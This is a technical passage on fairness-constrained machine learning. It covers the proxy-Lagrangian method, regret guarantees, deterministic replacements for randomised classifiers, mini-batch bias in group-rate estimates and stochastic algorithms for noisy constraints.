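The proxy is never smaller than the true violation $g_k$, so a model that satisfies the proxy constraint also satisfies parity. The proxy is convex in the scores, so it is convex in the parameters of a linear model but usually not in those of a neural network.

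If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the formula simplifies to $1 - \kappa$ plus the average score of the population minus the average score of group $k$. A gradient step on the proxy therefore raises the group's scores relative to everyone else's, which makes sense when the group's approval rate is too low. But the proxy's value is a poor indicator of whether parity holds. If two groups have identical scores between −1 and 1, the true violation at a slack of 0.02 is −0.02, but the proxy violation is 0.98.

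### Two payoff functions

The model player and the multiplier player now have different objectives:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(\theta, \lambda) = \lambda_1 g_0(\theta) + \lambda_2\, \tilde g_1(\theta) + \dots + \lambda_{m+1}\, \tilde g_m(\theta)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda(\theta, \lambda) = \lambda_2\, g_1(\theta) + \dots + \lambda_{m+1}\, g_m(\theta)$$

The model player minimises $\mathcal{L}_\theta$, which contains the proxies, and the multiplier player maximises $\mathcal{L}_\lambda$, which contains the true constraints. The weight on the training loss is now $\lambda_1$, and the weight on constraint $i$ is $\lambda_{i+1}$. The $m+1$ weights are non-negative and add up to one. The set of all such weight vectors is called a simplex.

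The best model depends only on the ratios between the weights. A weight of 0.2 on the loss and 0.8 on a constraint has the same effect as a multiplier of 4 in the ordinary Lagrangian. The simplex also removes the need to choose an upper limit $R$ for the multipliers.

The multiplier player's payoff is zero for weight on the loss, positive for weight on a violated constraint, and negative for weight on a satisfied one. Its best reply is therefore to put all the weight on the most violated constraint, or on the loss if no constraint is violated. As a result, $\lambda_1$, the weight on the loss, is high in rounds where the recent models satisfied the constraints and low where they did not.

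Because the players' payoffs differ, the game is no longer zero-sum and the minimax theorem does not apply. Finding a mixed equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete, so no efficient general algorithm is known. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker kind of equilibrium is enough, and they designed their algorithm to find one.

### The algorithm

The version with gradient steps runs as follows.

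1. Set the model's parameters to zero. Fill a square matrix $M$ of $m+1$ rows and $m+1$ columns with the value $1/(m+1)$.
2. Compute the weights $\lambda$ as the stationary distribution of $M$: the non-negative numbers, adding up to one, that $M$ leaves unchanged, so that $M\lambda = \lambda$.
3. Estimate the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ with respect to the parameters, at the current weights.
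4. Estimate the true violations by counting decisions, and write them as a list $\Delta = (0, g_1, \dots, g_m)$. The zero belongs to the training loss, which does not appear in $\mathcal{L}_\lambda$.
5. Move the parameters a small step against the gradient. If they leave the permitted range, move them to the nearest point inside it.
6. Multiply each entry $M_{ij}$ by $\exp(\eta\, \Delta_i \lambda_j)$, where $\eta$ is the multiplier player's step size.
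7. Divide each column by its sum, so that it adds up to one again, and return to step 2.

After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns every model and every set of weights that it produced.

Column $j$ of the matrix specifies how to redistribute the weight on item $j$, and the entry $M_{ij}$ is the share that would go to item $i$. When constraint $i$ is violated, the entries in row $i$ grow, so every column sends more weight to that constraint. Because the exponent includes the factor $\lambda_j$, column $j$ changes most in rounds when item $j$ has a lot of weight. The stationary distribution is the allocation that stays the same when all the columns are applied at once.

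### One round with numbers

Suppose there is one constraint. The overall positive-prediction rate is 0.30, the group's rate is 0.18 and the slack is 0.05, so the violation is 0.30 − 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.07. All four entries of $M$ start at 0.5, and the weights are (0.5, 0.5). In this round the model player takes a step that lowers half the training loss plus half the proxy.

With a step size of 1, the exponent in the constraint's row is 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035. Both entries in that row grow from 0.5 to 0.518, while the entries in the loss's row stay at 0.5. Each column adds up to 1.018, and dividing by this sum gives 0.491 and 0.509. The two columns are identical, so the stationary distribution equals either of them, and the new weights are about (0.491, 0.509). In the ordinary Lagrangian, this corresponds to the multiplier rising from 1 to 1.036.

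If the next model has the same violation, the weights become (0.4825, 0.5175). The columns now differ slightly, because the constraint carried more weight than the loss in that round. If the violation in the first round had been −0.07, the weights would have moved the other way, to (0.509, 0.491).

The multiplier player does not use the proxy's value in this calculation. If it used the hinge, a model with identical scores in both groups would show a violation of almost 1, and the weight on the constraint would keep rising even though parity already held.

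### External and swap regret

The guarantee for the method depends on how much each player could have gained in hindsight. External regret compares a player's average result with the result of the best single choice, kept for all rounds. The model player needs low external regret:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_\theta(\theta_t, \lambda_t) - \min_{\theta}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_\theta(\theta, \lambda_t) \le \epsilon_\theta$$

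Swap regret compares the player's result with the best rule of the form "whenever there was weight on this item, move it to that one". The rule stays fixed, but the weights it produces can differ from round to round. The multiplier player needs low swap regret, where $M^*$ ranges over all matrices whose columns are non-negative and add up to one:

$$\max_{M^*}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_\lambda(\theta_t, M^*\lambda_t) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_\lambda(\theta_t, \lambda_t) \le \epsilon_\lambda$$

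Low swap regret implies low external regret, since "move everything to item $i$" is one possible swapping rule. The algorithm achieves low swap regret by using the stationary distribution of a matrix $M$ as the weights $\lambda$. Because $M\lambda = \lambda$, reallocating the weights according to $M$ leaves their payoff unchanged. The exponential update ensures that no fixed matrix would have given a much higher payoff than the sequence of matrices did, so no fixed swapping rule would have improved the weights' payoff by much.

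### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Theorem 2 of Cotter and colleagues concerns a randomised classifier that draws the model $\theta_t$ with a probability proportional to $\lambda_{1}$ in round $t$. Models from rounds with a high weight on the loss, which are rounds when the constraints mostly held, therefore turn up more often. Write $\bar\theta$ for the drawn model and $\bar\lambda_1$ for the average weight on the loss. If the two regrets are at most $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_\lambda$, then

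$$\max_i \mathbb{E}[g_i(\bar\theta)] \le \frac{\epsilon_\lambda}{\bar\lambda_1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[g_0(\bar\theta)] \le \min_{\theta^*:\ \tilde g_i(\theta^*) \le 0\ \text{for all } i} g_0(\theta^*) + \frac{\epsilon_\theta + \epsilon_\lambda}{\bar\lambda_1}$$

The bound on violations applies to the true constraints. The proof uses a rule that moves all weight from the loss to constraint $i$ and leaves the other weights unchanged. Weight on the loss contributes nothing to the multiplier player's payoff, so this rule would have added the average of $\lambda_1 g_i(\theta_t)$ to that payoff. Low swap regret means this average is at most $\epsilon_\lambda$. Dividing by $\bar\lambda_1$ gives the drawn model's expected violation of constraint $i$, which is therefore at most $\epsilon_\lambda/\bar\lambda_1$.

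Low external regret would not be enough for this proof when there are two constraints. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, there is no slack, and the models alternate between two states.

| State (half the rounds each) | Violation for group B | Violation for group A | Where the weight is | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B is 20 points behind | +0.10 | −0.10 | All on the loss | 0 |
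| Group A is 20 points behind | −0.10 | +0.10 | All on group A's constraint | 0.10 |

The multiplier player earns 0.05 on average, and any fixed choice would have earned zero, so its external regret is negative. But the randomised classifier has an expected violation of 0.10, because it draws models only from rounds with weight on the loss, and group B is 20 points behind in all of those rounds. The player's swap regret is positive, because moving the loss's weight to group B's constraint would have raised its average payoff to 0.10.

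The bound on the training loss is weaker, because it compares the classifier only with models that satisfy the proxies. In the proof, the multiplier player could move all weight to the loss and receive a payoff of zero, so its actual payoff is at least $-\epsilon_\lambda$. Since the proxies are at least as large as the true violations, the model player's penalties are also at least $-\epsilon_\lambda$ on average. The proof then compares the model player's total with that of a fixed model $\theta^*$. The bound follows if $\theta^*$ satisfies every proxy, because its penalties are then zero or negative, but the argument fails if $\theta^*$ satisfies only the true constraints, because its proxy penalties may be positive.

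Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee on the loss is no better than the one they would get by using the proxies for both players. They expect better results in practice because more models satisfy the true constraints than satisfy the proxies, so the method has more models to choose from.

This limit is severe for parity constraints with hinge proxies. For any score $f$, the approval hinge and the refusal hinge add up to at least 2. If the bank constrains both groups, averaging the left sides of the two rewritten constraints, weighted by each group's share of applicants, gives the average of that sum over all applicants, which is also at least 2. Each proxy requires its left side to be at most 1.02, so no model can satisfy both, whatever its architecture. The theorem's comparison of the training loss with that of the best model satisfying the proxies is then vacuous. Constraining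 only group B makes the proxy satisfiable, but any model that satisfies it must approve group B at a rate at least 63 percentage points above group A's. Cancelling group B's own members out of the overall rate before applying the hinges gives a tighter proxy that removes this distortion, but the tighter proxies still conflict when both groups are constrained.

The size of $\bar\lambda_1$ matters as well, because both bounds divide by it. Theorem 2 also gives a lower limit for it, provided that some model satisfies every proxy by a margin $\gamma$:

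$$\bar\lambda_1 \ge \frac{\gamma - \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_\lambda}{\gamma + B}$$

Here $B$ is the range of the training loss. With a margin of 0.1, a range of 1 and both regrets at 0.01, the average weight on the loss is at least 0.073, and the expected violation is at most 0.14. This bound on the violation is loose for a developer who wants a slack of 0.02. With hinge proxies for both groups, the required margin does not exist.

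### Where the proof needs convexity or an oracle

Theorem 2 applies to any sequence of models and weights with low regret, but leaves open which procedures produce such a sequence. The matrix update always achieves low regret for the multiplier player, because $\mathcal{L}_\lambda$ is linear in the weights for any model.

Low regret is harder to guarantee for the model player. Cotter and colleagues prove it for gradient steps only if the training loss and the proxies are convex in the parameters, as they are for a linear model with hinge functions. This condition is weaker than the ordinary Lagrangian's, which also requires the true constraints to be convex. For non-convex models, they replace the gradient step with the oracle described earlier, a solver that nearly minimises any weighted sum it is given, and the solver's error $\rho$ takes the place of $\epsilon_\theta$.

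Neither case covers ordinary neural network training, where the loss is not convex and no such oracle exists. The oracle case is also a little odd. Proxies are used because gradient descent cannot handle rates, but a true oracle could minimise the rates directly, and *Two-Player Games* acknowledges that proxies would then be unnecessary.

Part of the guarantee carries over to networks. The bound on violations depends only on the multiplier player's regret and $\bar\lambda_1$, so it holds even if the model player does badly. After a training run, a developer can read $\bar\lambda_1$ from the recorded weights and compute a valid bound on the average violation over the training data. The theory doesn't guarantee in advance that this bound will be useful. If gradient descent never finds a model that satisfies the constraints, the weight on the loss shrinks towards zero and the bound becomes too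 large to be informative.

The worst-case guarantees also require many rounds. With two constraints whose violations never exceed 1 in size, and exact rates in every round, guaranteeing an $\epsilon_\lambda$ of 0.02 takes about 33,000 rounds, or about 264,000 with ten constraints. If the algorithm instead uses random estimates that are correct on average, the two-constraint case takes about 4 million rounds for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability.

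### The variant without swap regret

The matrix is needed only to control swap regret, and Cotter and colleagues also describe a simpler algorithm that replaces it with ordinary multipliers. The model player takes a gradient step on the training loss plus each proxy times its multiplier. The multiplier player multiplies each true violation by a step size, adds the result to the corresponding multiplier, and keeps the multipliers non-negative and their sum below a limit $R$. In the example above, one round with a step size of 1 raises the multiplier by 0.07.

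This is the most direct way to combine proxies with the classical method, and it aims only at low external regret. Cotter and colleagues say they have no theoretical justification for it, but that it "makes intuitive sense, and works well in practice". The algorithm's caption assigns the proxies to the multiplier player and the true constraints to the model player. This must be a slip, because the model player would then have no gradient.

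### Keeping at most m+1 models

To avoid storing every model that training produces, Cotter and colleagues add a second phase that selects a few. The developer takes the saved models, or a sample of them, and measures each one's training loss and true violations. A linear programme then finds the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$ that give the lowest average loss while keeping every average violation within a tolerance $\epsilon$:

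$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\, g_0(\theta_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\, g_i(\theta_t) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to one. Suppose training produces two models, P and Q, and there is a single constraint with a tolerance of zero.

| Model | Error | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | +0.04 |
| Q | 0.14 | −0.02 |

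Suppose model P has an error of 0.10 and a constraint violation of 0.04, while model Q has an error of 0.14 and a violation of −0.02. If a mixture draws P with probability $w$ and Q otherwise, its average violation is $0.04w - 0.02(1 - w)$, which is zero at $w = 1/3$. Its average error is then 0.10/3 + 0.14 × 2/3 ≈ 0.127, which is lower than Q's. Although a third model with an error of 0.13 and a violation of exactly zero would satisfy the constraint by itself, it would get no weight in the best mixture because its error is above 0.127.

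An optimal solution of this kind never needs more than $m+1$ models. A linear programme always has an optimal solution at a corner of the set of allowed solutions. With $T$ unknown probabilities, at least $T$ of the conditions hold with equality at a corner. One of these is that the probabilities add up to one, and at most $m$ are limits on violations. At least $T - m - 1$ must therefore have the form $p_t = 0$, which leaves at most $m+1$ probabilities above zero. Parity needs up to three models for two groups and up to eleven for ten groups.

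The argument depends only on the number of conditions, so it holds for yes-or-no rates and for neural networks. If the tolerance equals the bound in Theorem 2, the original mixture is an allowed solution, so the smaller mixture's training loss is no higher than the original's. In practice, Cotter and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest tolerance at which a solution exists.

### Objections to random decisions

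Even a mixture of two models makes some decisions by chance. An applicant whom P would approve and Q would refuse gets the loan with probability 1/3. If the bank redraws the model for each application, this person has an 87% chance of at least one approval in five applications.

*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) lists practical objections to randomised classifiers. They are hard to test, debug and visualise, they complicate the systems around them, and some practitioners reject them on ethical grounds. In some uses, randomness also defeats the classifier's purpose. For example, a spam filter that randomly lets through 1% of attempts will fail against a spammer who sends the same message hundreds of times.

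The ethical objection does not apply everywhere. People often accept a lottery as fair if they trust the procedure, whatever their own result, and Cotter and colleagues note that randomness may be desirable in such cases. The guarantees also depend on randomness. Cotter and colleagues knew of no algorithm for non-convex constraints of this kind that had a theoretical guarantee and produced a single deterministic model.

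### Deterministic replacements

A developer can train a randomised classifier and then look for a fixed rule with nearly the same approval rates. The mixture gives each applicant an approval probability $f(x)$, which in the example is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. From here on, $f$ stands for this probability, not a score. A fixed rule cannot match every rate closely if many people share the same profile. If 10% of a group have identical features and an approval probability of 1/3, a fixed rule must approve all of them or none, so some rate that the developer could measure on the group will be off by at least 3.3 percentage points.

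The standard replacement approves everyone whose approval probability is above one half. For the mixture of P and Q, this gives Q, because Q has two thirds of the weight, so the benefit of mixing is lost. If the weights were reversed, the result would be P, which violates the constraint. The error of this method does not shrink as the population becomes more varied. For example, if everyone had an approval probability of 0.51, it would approve everyone.

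A hash function can imitate the random draw by turning each applicant's features into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same features. The classifier approves the applicant if $f(x)$ is at least that number. Cotter and colleagues prove that the rates then stay close to those of the mixture if no profile is too common. For two rates, with 95% probability and a fine enough hash, the error is at most about one percentage point for a group of 100,000 equally common profiles and 16 points for a group of 400. The second bound is too loose to show that a bank meets a slack of 0.02, although typical errors are much smaller.

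A hashed classifier gives the same person the same answer every time, but it may approve one applicant and refuse another who earns a dollar more. A spammer could get through by adding a space to the message. To reduce this inconsistency, the developer can sort similar people into clusters and use one hash number per cluster. Using fewer clusters makes treatment more consistent but the rates less accurate, and somebody has to decide who counts as similar.

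When the randomised classifier is a mixture of a few models, variable binning gives a better compromise. It divides each cluster into sections sized to match the mixture's probabilities and assigns each section to one model. In the example, about a third of each cluster would always get P's decision and the rest Q's. Cotter and colleagues tested the replacements on tasks that required similar accuracy trade-offs across groups. On law school data, thresholding changed the training objective by 0.118 and the fairness measure by 0.12. Hashing changed them by 0.004 and 0.01, and variable binning by 0.000 and 0.01. On COMPAS, the three methods were almost equally close to the original.

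In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) examined how differently hashing can treat similar people. They call a classifier metric-fair if the difference between two people's approval probabilities is at most a constant times the distance between them, plus a small allowance. In their counterexample, everyone is very close together and has an approval probability just above or just below one half, so the randomised classifier treats them almost identically. After hashing, any two of them get different decisions about half the time, as they would with independent coin tosses.

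At the other extreme, the developer can draw one random threshold and use it for everyone. Wu and colleagues prove that this preserves metric fairness on average over the draw, and that no method does better. The rates are also right on average, but the developer draws only once. For the mixture of P and Q, the draw is equally likely to give a rule that approves everyone whom either model would approve, Q itself, or a rule that approves only those whom both would approve. Q satisfies the constraint, but either of the other two rules may violate it.

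Their own method uses locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give nearby inputs the same value. Similar applicants then usually face the same threshold, while the population as a whole faces many different ones, which keeps the rates stable. The constant in the fairness condition rises by at most one half, and the allowance by a small amount that the developer can choose. The method doesn't depend on how the randomised classifier was trained, so a developer could apply it to the output of the proxy-Lagrangian method. But it requires a measure of distance between applicants for which such a hash function exists, and choosing that measure for loans means deciding which differences between people should count.

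## Errors from estimating group rates on mini-batches

The proxy-Lagrangian guarantees still hold with random estimates of the constraints, provided the estimates are unbiased. Mini-batches give unbiased estimates for some formulations of the parity constraint but not others. Even unbiased estimates are very noisy for small groups, and this noise affects the multipliers.

### The noise in one batch

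Take a batch of $n$ examples in which a minority makes up the share $q$. If the true positive-prediction rates are $p_B$ for the minority and $p_A$ for everyone else, the standard error of the estimated gap between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{nq} + \frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n(1-q)}}$$

A batch of 128 examples with a 10% minority contains about 13 minority members and 115 others. If both groups have a true positive prediction rate of 0.2, the minority contributes 0.0125 to the variance of the estimated gap and the majority 0.0014, so the standard error is about 0.118. About one batch in eleven therefore has an estimated gap of more than 20 points in either direction, even though the true gap is zero. If the constraint compares the minority with the overall rate instead, the gap and its standard error are both multiplied by 0.9, which reduces the standard error to 0.106. Group counts also vary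 from batch to batch, which makes the actual standard errors slightly larger than these estimates.

This error is six times as large as a slack of 0.02. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so reducing it to 0.02 takes a batch of about 4,400 examples, or about 40,000 for a minority group that makes up 1% of the data.

Very small groups cause a second problem. A random batch of 128 contains nobody from a 1% group with probability $0.99^{128}$, or about 28%, leaving no rate to compute. If the group's true rate is 20% and the code records zero in those batches, the average estimate is 14.5%, which creates a false gap of 5.5 points. Skipping the constraint in those batches avoids the error. Alternatively, the developer can divide the number of the group's positive decisions by the expected number of group members in a batch, 1.28 here. That estimate is correct on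 average and needs no special case for empty batches, but it is noisier, especially when positive decisions are common.

### Estimates that are wrong on average

Averaging over many batches reduces noise but not bias. The mini-batch estimate of the signed gap, one group's rate minus the other's, is unbiased as long as both groups are present. A random gap of +0.1 in one batch offsets a gap of −0.1 in another.

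The gaps no longer cancel if we take absolute values, because both batches then give 0.1. With a true gap of zero and a standard error of 0.118, the average absolute gap is about 0.094. Squaring causes the same problem, because the average squared gap is the true squared gap plus the variance of the estimate. A squared-gap penalty computed batch by batch therefore also penalises variation in the predictions within each group. The model can lower this penalty by giving everyone nearly the same score, which doesn't improve parity if the groups' rates were already equal.

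*FNNC* (Padala and Gujar) trains a small neural network with a Lagrange multiplier on the absolute gap in group rates, computed in each batch and averaged over batches. The constraint requires this average to stay below a tolerance, which was 0.01 for parity in the experiments. The batches contain 500 or 1,000 examples "to get proper estimates". For yes-or-no decisions with a 10% minority and rates of 0.2, the absolute gap averages 0.034 even in batches of 1,000 when the true gap is zero. *FNNC*'s estimates are less noisy because they average predicted probabilities, but they are still biased.

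The simplest fix is to write two-sided parity as two signed constraints, each with its own multiplier, as the proxy-Lagrangian method already does. The hinge proxy also avoids the problem, because it applies the hinge to each person before averaging.

Taking a maximum also causes bias, which matters when there are many groups because the largest violation is a natural summary of parity. If ten groups have no true violation and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 0.118, the largest of the ten estimates averages about 0.18.

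### From noisy rates to multipliers

While a multiplier is well above zero, errors in the estimated violations cancel over time. They don't fully cancel when the constraint is satisfied, because the multiplier should then be zero and the plain update clips negative values. Clipping removes part of the downward errors and none of the upward ones.

Suppose the two groups have equal rates and the slack is 0.02, so the true violation is −0.02. If the batch estimate has a standard error of 0.118, the constraint appears violated in 43% of batches. If the model is held fixed and the multiplier's step size is 1, the multiplier fluctuates around an average of about 0.28 instead of settling at zero. In the toy loan problem, a multiplier of 0.28 narrows the gap by 1.4 points, so the model loses accuracy for a constraint it already meets. When the developer constrains both directions, both multipliers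 drift upwards and their effects on the scores partly cancel.

This unwanted average is proportional to the step size, so a step size of 0.1 reduces it to 0.028. However, a constraint with a real violation then also gains weight ten times more slowly. Increasing the batch size reduces the average more than proportionally. With 512 examples and a step size of 1, it falls to about 0.06.

Another option is to update the multiplier with a running average of the violations. If each new estimate gets a weight of 0.1 and the old average 0.9, the standard error falls from 0.118 to 0.027, and the satisfied constraint appears violated 23% of the time. Raising the old average's weight to 0.944 reduces the error to 0.02, which is equivalent to averaging about 35 batches, or the same 4,400 examples as before, but each batch comes from a different version of the model. If the model is changing quickly,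 the average is out of date, and the delay can worsen the oscillation between the two players.

The model's updates are also noisy. In the example, the minority's part of the proxy's gradient comes from 13 people. The multiplier scales the proxy's gradient, so the noise in the model's updates grows with the multiplier.

### Changing who is in the batch

A developer can draw the same number of examples from each group. With 64 from the minority and 64 from the majority, the standard error in the example falls from 0.118 to 0.071, and every batch contains both groups. Reaching a standard error of 0.02 takes 1,600 examples instead of 4,400. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) sample this way whenever they estimate constraints in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*.

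Sampling groups equally makes the batch unrepresentative of the population, so the developer must weight the groups by their true shares when computing the overall rate, and must either reweight the training loss or estimate it on a separate random batch. If there are ten groups, a batch of 128 has about 13 examples from each, so the estimate for a group that makes up 10% of the population is no better than under random sampling. Equal sampling also repeatedly draws the same few people from a very small group.

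*FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the composition of each batch to make the classifier fairer. Once per epoch (one pass through the training data), it computes the model's error rate for each combination of group and label, then samples more examples from the combinations where the model does worse. Training is still ordinary gradient descent. A batch with altered proportions gives an unbiased gradient of a reweighted loss, so the sampling proportions serve the same function as Lagrange multipliers.

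Equal opportunity requires adjusting only one proportion, and each update moves it by a fixed amount in the direction that favours the disadvantaged group. Roh and colleagues prove that each update brings the proportion closer to its best value by that amount until it is within one step. The proof assumes that the model fully minimises the reweighted loss at each stage and that the loss meets a condition that convex losses generally satisfy. It does not cover statistical parity, which needs two proportions.

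They also enforce parity indirectly. They require the same error rate on positive and negative labels within each group when the four combinations of group and label are equal in size. False approvals then offset wrong refusals, so parity holds, but only at an approval rate of one half. They adapt the condition for combinations of unequal size. Large networks pose a further difficulty, because a network that can fit every training label will do so under any sampling proportions. Its approval rates on the training data will then equal the groups' base rates, however far apart those are.

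### Turning a square into something linear

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, keep a squared measure of disparity and remove its bias. Their measure, exponential Rényi mutual information, is zero exactly when parity holds. For two groups and yes-or-no decisions it equals

$$\frac{q(1-q)\,(p_A-p_B)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the overall rate. In the loan example, with rates of 50% and 37.5%, it is about 0.015.

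The method rests on an identity. For any gap $g$,

$$g^2 = \max_w\,(2wg - w^2)$$

with the maximum at $w = g$. For a fixed $w$, the expression in brackets is linear in $g$, so a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gap gives an unbiased estimate of the whole expression. The algorithm therefore treats $w$ as another variable. At each step it moves the model downhill and $w$ uphill, using the same batch for both. The value of $w$ at any step comes from earlier batches, so its errors are independent of those in the current one. If the algorithm instead set $w$ to the current batch's gap, the expression would become the squared estimate again and the bias would return.

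With several groups and classes, $w$ becomes a matrix. The algorithm computes the group shares once, from the full data set, so a batch with no minority members is not a problem.

Lowy and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges for any batch size, even one. The proof assumes that the loss and the predicted probabilities are smooth in the parameters, that every group appears in the data, and that the model's average probability for each class never falls below a fixed minimum. The algorithm then reaches a point where the expected gradient is at most $\varepsilon$ after a number of gradient evaluations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^5$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 32 times as many evaluations. Without the minimum on class probabilities, the exponent is 8 and the factor is 256.

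In their comparison, five earlier methods came with code for mini-batch training. Four of them used biased gradients, and none had a convergence guarantee for small batches. In an experiment with logistic regression on the Adult income data, their method with a batch of 4 nearly matched its own full-batch results. With a batch of 1, the three rival methods did no better than a baseline that replaces random predictions with the majority label. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) finds the same problem in a related method, where running the full-data algorithm on mini-batches does not converge and gives biased measures of fairness. *f-FERM* (2023) extends the maximisation approach to a broader family of disparity measures, again with batches as small as one.

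This is a penalty with a fixed weight, so the theorem does not guarantee any particular parity gap. The measure also uses predicted probabilities instead of counted decisions.

### Three algorithms for noisy constraints

Other optimisation researchers keep the constraints and study how to satisfy them using samples. Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed recent algorithms, found only three that handle both noisy constraints and inequalities, and implemented all three for neural networks. Their fairness constraints limit the difference between groups' average losses, which is continuous, rather than the difference between positive-prediction rates.

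The stochastic smoothed and linearised augmented Lagrangian method (SSL-ALM) adds the augmented Lagrangian's squared penalty on the constraint. The gradient of half the squared constraint is the constraint's value times its gradient, and estimating both factors on the same sample gives a biased product. Suppose a sample's constraint value is $\zeta x$, where $\zeta$ is random with mean 1 and variance 1. The true constraint value is $x$ and its gradient is 1, so the product should be $x$. On a single sample the product is $\zeta^2 x$, which averages $2x$. Using an independent sample for each factor gives the correct average, $x$.

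Each step of the method, as Kliachkin and colleagues apply it, runs as follows.

1. Draw one sample for the loss and two for the constraints.
2. Add a step size times the constraint value on the first constraint sample to each multiplier.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss plus the weighted constraints, with the penalty's gradient taken from the first constraint sample and its value from the second.
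4. Add a pull towards an anchor, a slowly moving copy of the model, and take a gradient step.
5. Move the anchor part of the way towards the model as it stood before the gradient step.

The anchor damps the effect of any single noisy batch. The method adds a non-negative slack variable to turn the inequality into an equality, so clipping at zero applies to the slack variable instead of the multiplier. A small bias remains because step 2 puts the first sample's constraint value into the multiplier, and step 3 multiplies the multiplier by the same sample's gradient. The update therefore still contains the biased product, scaled by the multiplier's step size, which was 0.05 or less in the experiments.

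In *Stochastic Smoothed Primal-Dual Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization with Linear Inequality Constraints*, Huang, Zhang and Alacaoglu (2025) prove that the smoothed primal-dual method achieves an optimal rate, with the number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, for smooth non-convex losses and linear constraints. The proof does not apply to fairness constraints, because a group's average loss or approval rate is not linear in a neural network's parameters. Kliachkin and colleagues used the method anyway because they found no alternative with a suitable theory.

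**An unbiased direction from random batch sizes.** At each step, Stochastic Ghost replaces the loss and the constraints with simple local approximations and solves a small problem for the best direction to move. It has no multiplier to update. It relaxes the constraints just enough that the small problem always has a solution, even when the current model violates them badly.

The solution of a problem with noisy inputs is not correct on average, for the same reason that an absolute value is not. Larger batches shrink the error but never remove it. The method removes it with a randomised correction:

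1. Solve the small problem on one example.
2. Draw a level $\ell$ at random, with higher levels less likely, and then draw $2^{\ell+1}$ new examples.
3. Solve the problem on all the new examples, and separately on each half of them.
4. Subtract the average of the two half-batch solutions from the full-batch solution. Divide the difference by the probability of having drawn level $\ell$, and add the result to the solution from the first step.

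On average, the difference at level $\ell$ equals the change in the expected solution when the batch size doubles from $2^\ell$ to $2^{\ell+1}$. Dividing by the probability of drawing level $\ell$ makes each level contribute its full change in expectation. These changes sum to the gap between the expected one-example solution and the infinite-batch solution.

With one typical choice of probabilities, a step uses 5.4 examples on average, but about one step in 180 uses 64 or more, and the batch size has no upper limit. Capping it brings back some of the bias. Rare levels also produce large corrections because the method divides by their small probabilities. Kliachkin and colleagues found that losses and constraint values varied more with this method than with the augmented Lagrangian.

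*Ghost Stochastic Approximation for Nonconvex Optimization with Expectation Constraints* (Choudhary, Facchinei and colleagues, 2023, rewritten November 2026) proves that the constraint violations converge to zero with probability one and that at least one limit point of training satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Every limit point satisfies them under a further condition on the loss values at such points. The theorem assumes smooth functions, bounded parameters, and an unbiased direction with limited variance. It also assumes that at every point training might visit, some direction reduces all the worst violations at once.

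The proof tracks the largest constraint violation, so it has to deal with the bias of the maximum. It sums each constraint's signed errors over many steps before taking the maximum, by which point most of the errors have cancelled.

The new version also contains a counterexample to the unbiased direction, in which the problem is to minimise $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ subject to $x \le 0$, with random noise in the constraint. The solution, where training should end, is $x = 0$, on the constraint's boundary. There the computed direction has a kink as a function of the noisy constraint value, so the difference in step 4 shrinks too slowly as batches double. No choice of level probabilities then gives both a finite variance and a finite average batch size. Choudhary and colleagues note that the counterexample rules out only this estimator.

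At each step, the stochastic switching subgradient method estimates the constraint on a batch. If the estimate is below a tolerance, the method takes a gradient step on the loss, and otherwise it takes one on the constraint. It uses no multipliers and has no subproblem to solve. At the end, it returns a model chosen at random from the later part of training.

Noise in the estimated group rates can make the method update the wrong objective. If the true violation is 0.05 above the tolerance and the estimate has a standard error of 0.118, about a third of the steps reduce the loss when they should reduce the violation. The opposite mistake becomes common when there are many groups. If ten groups each have a true violation of −0.02, with independent errors of the same size and a tolerance of zero, all ten appear satisfied only 0.3% of the time, so nearly every step works on constraints that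 the model already meets. A larger tolerance, or a batch large enough to estimate every group's rate accurately, reduces the problem.

The proof for this method allows functions with kinks but assumes that they are weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of the squared parameters would make them convex. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that the constraint that looks worst can keep changing. It replaces the maximum with a weighted average that gives near-worst constraints similar weight, which stops the method from jumping between them. Its guarantee needs $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, and assumes convex functions.

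| Method | Constraint data per step | Functions the proof covers | Constraints the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-ALM | Two samples | Smooth loss | Linear |
| Stochastic Ghost | Random number, no upper limit | Smooth loss | Smooth, with a common direction of improvement |
| Switching subgradient | One batch, plus a sample for a constraint step | Weakly convex loss, kinks allowed | Weakly convex, kinks allowed |

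### What the theory covers by the end of 2026

In 2025, Kliachkin and colleagues concluded that "there exists currently no algorithm with guarantees for such a general setting", meaning noisy inequality constraints on functions that are neither convex nor smooth. Most neural networks fall into this class because they use the ReLU activation, max(0, x), which has a kink at zero.

Work from 2026 partly closes the gap. The revised theorem of Choudhary and colleagues gives the strongest feasibility guarantee, that constraint violations vanish, but it excludes ReLU networks and depends on an estimator that can fail at the boundary.

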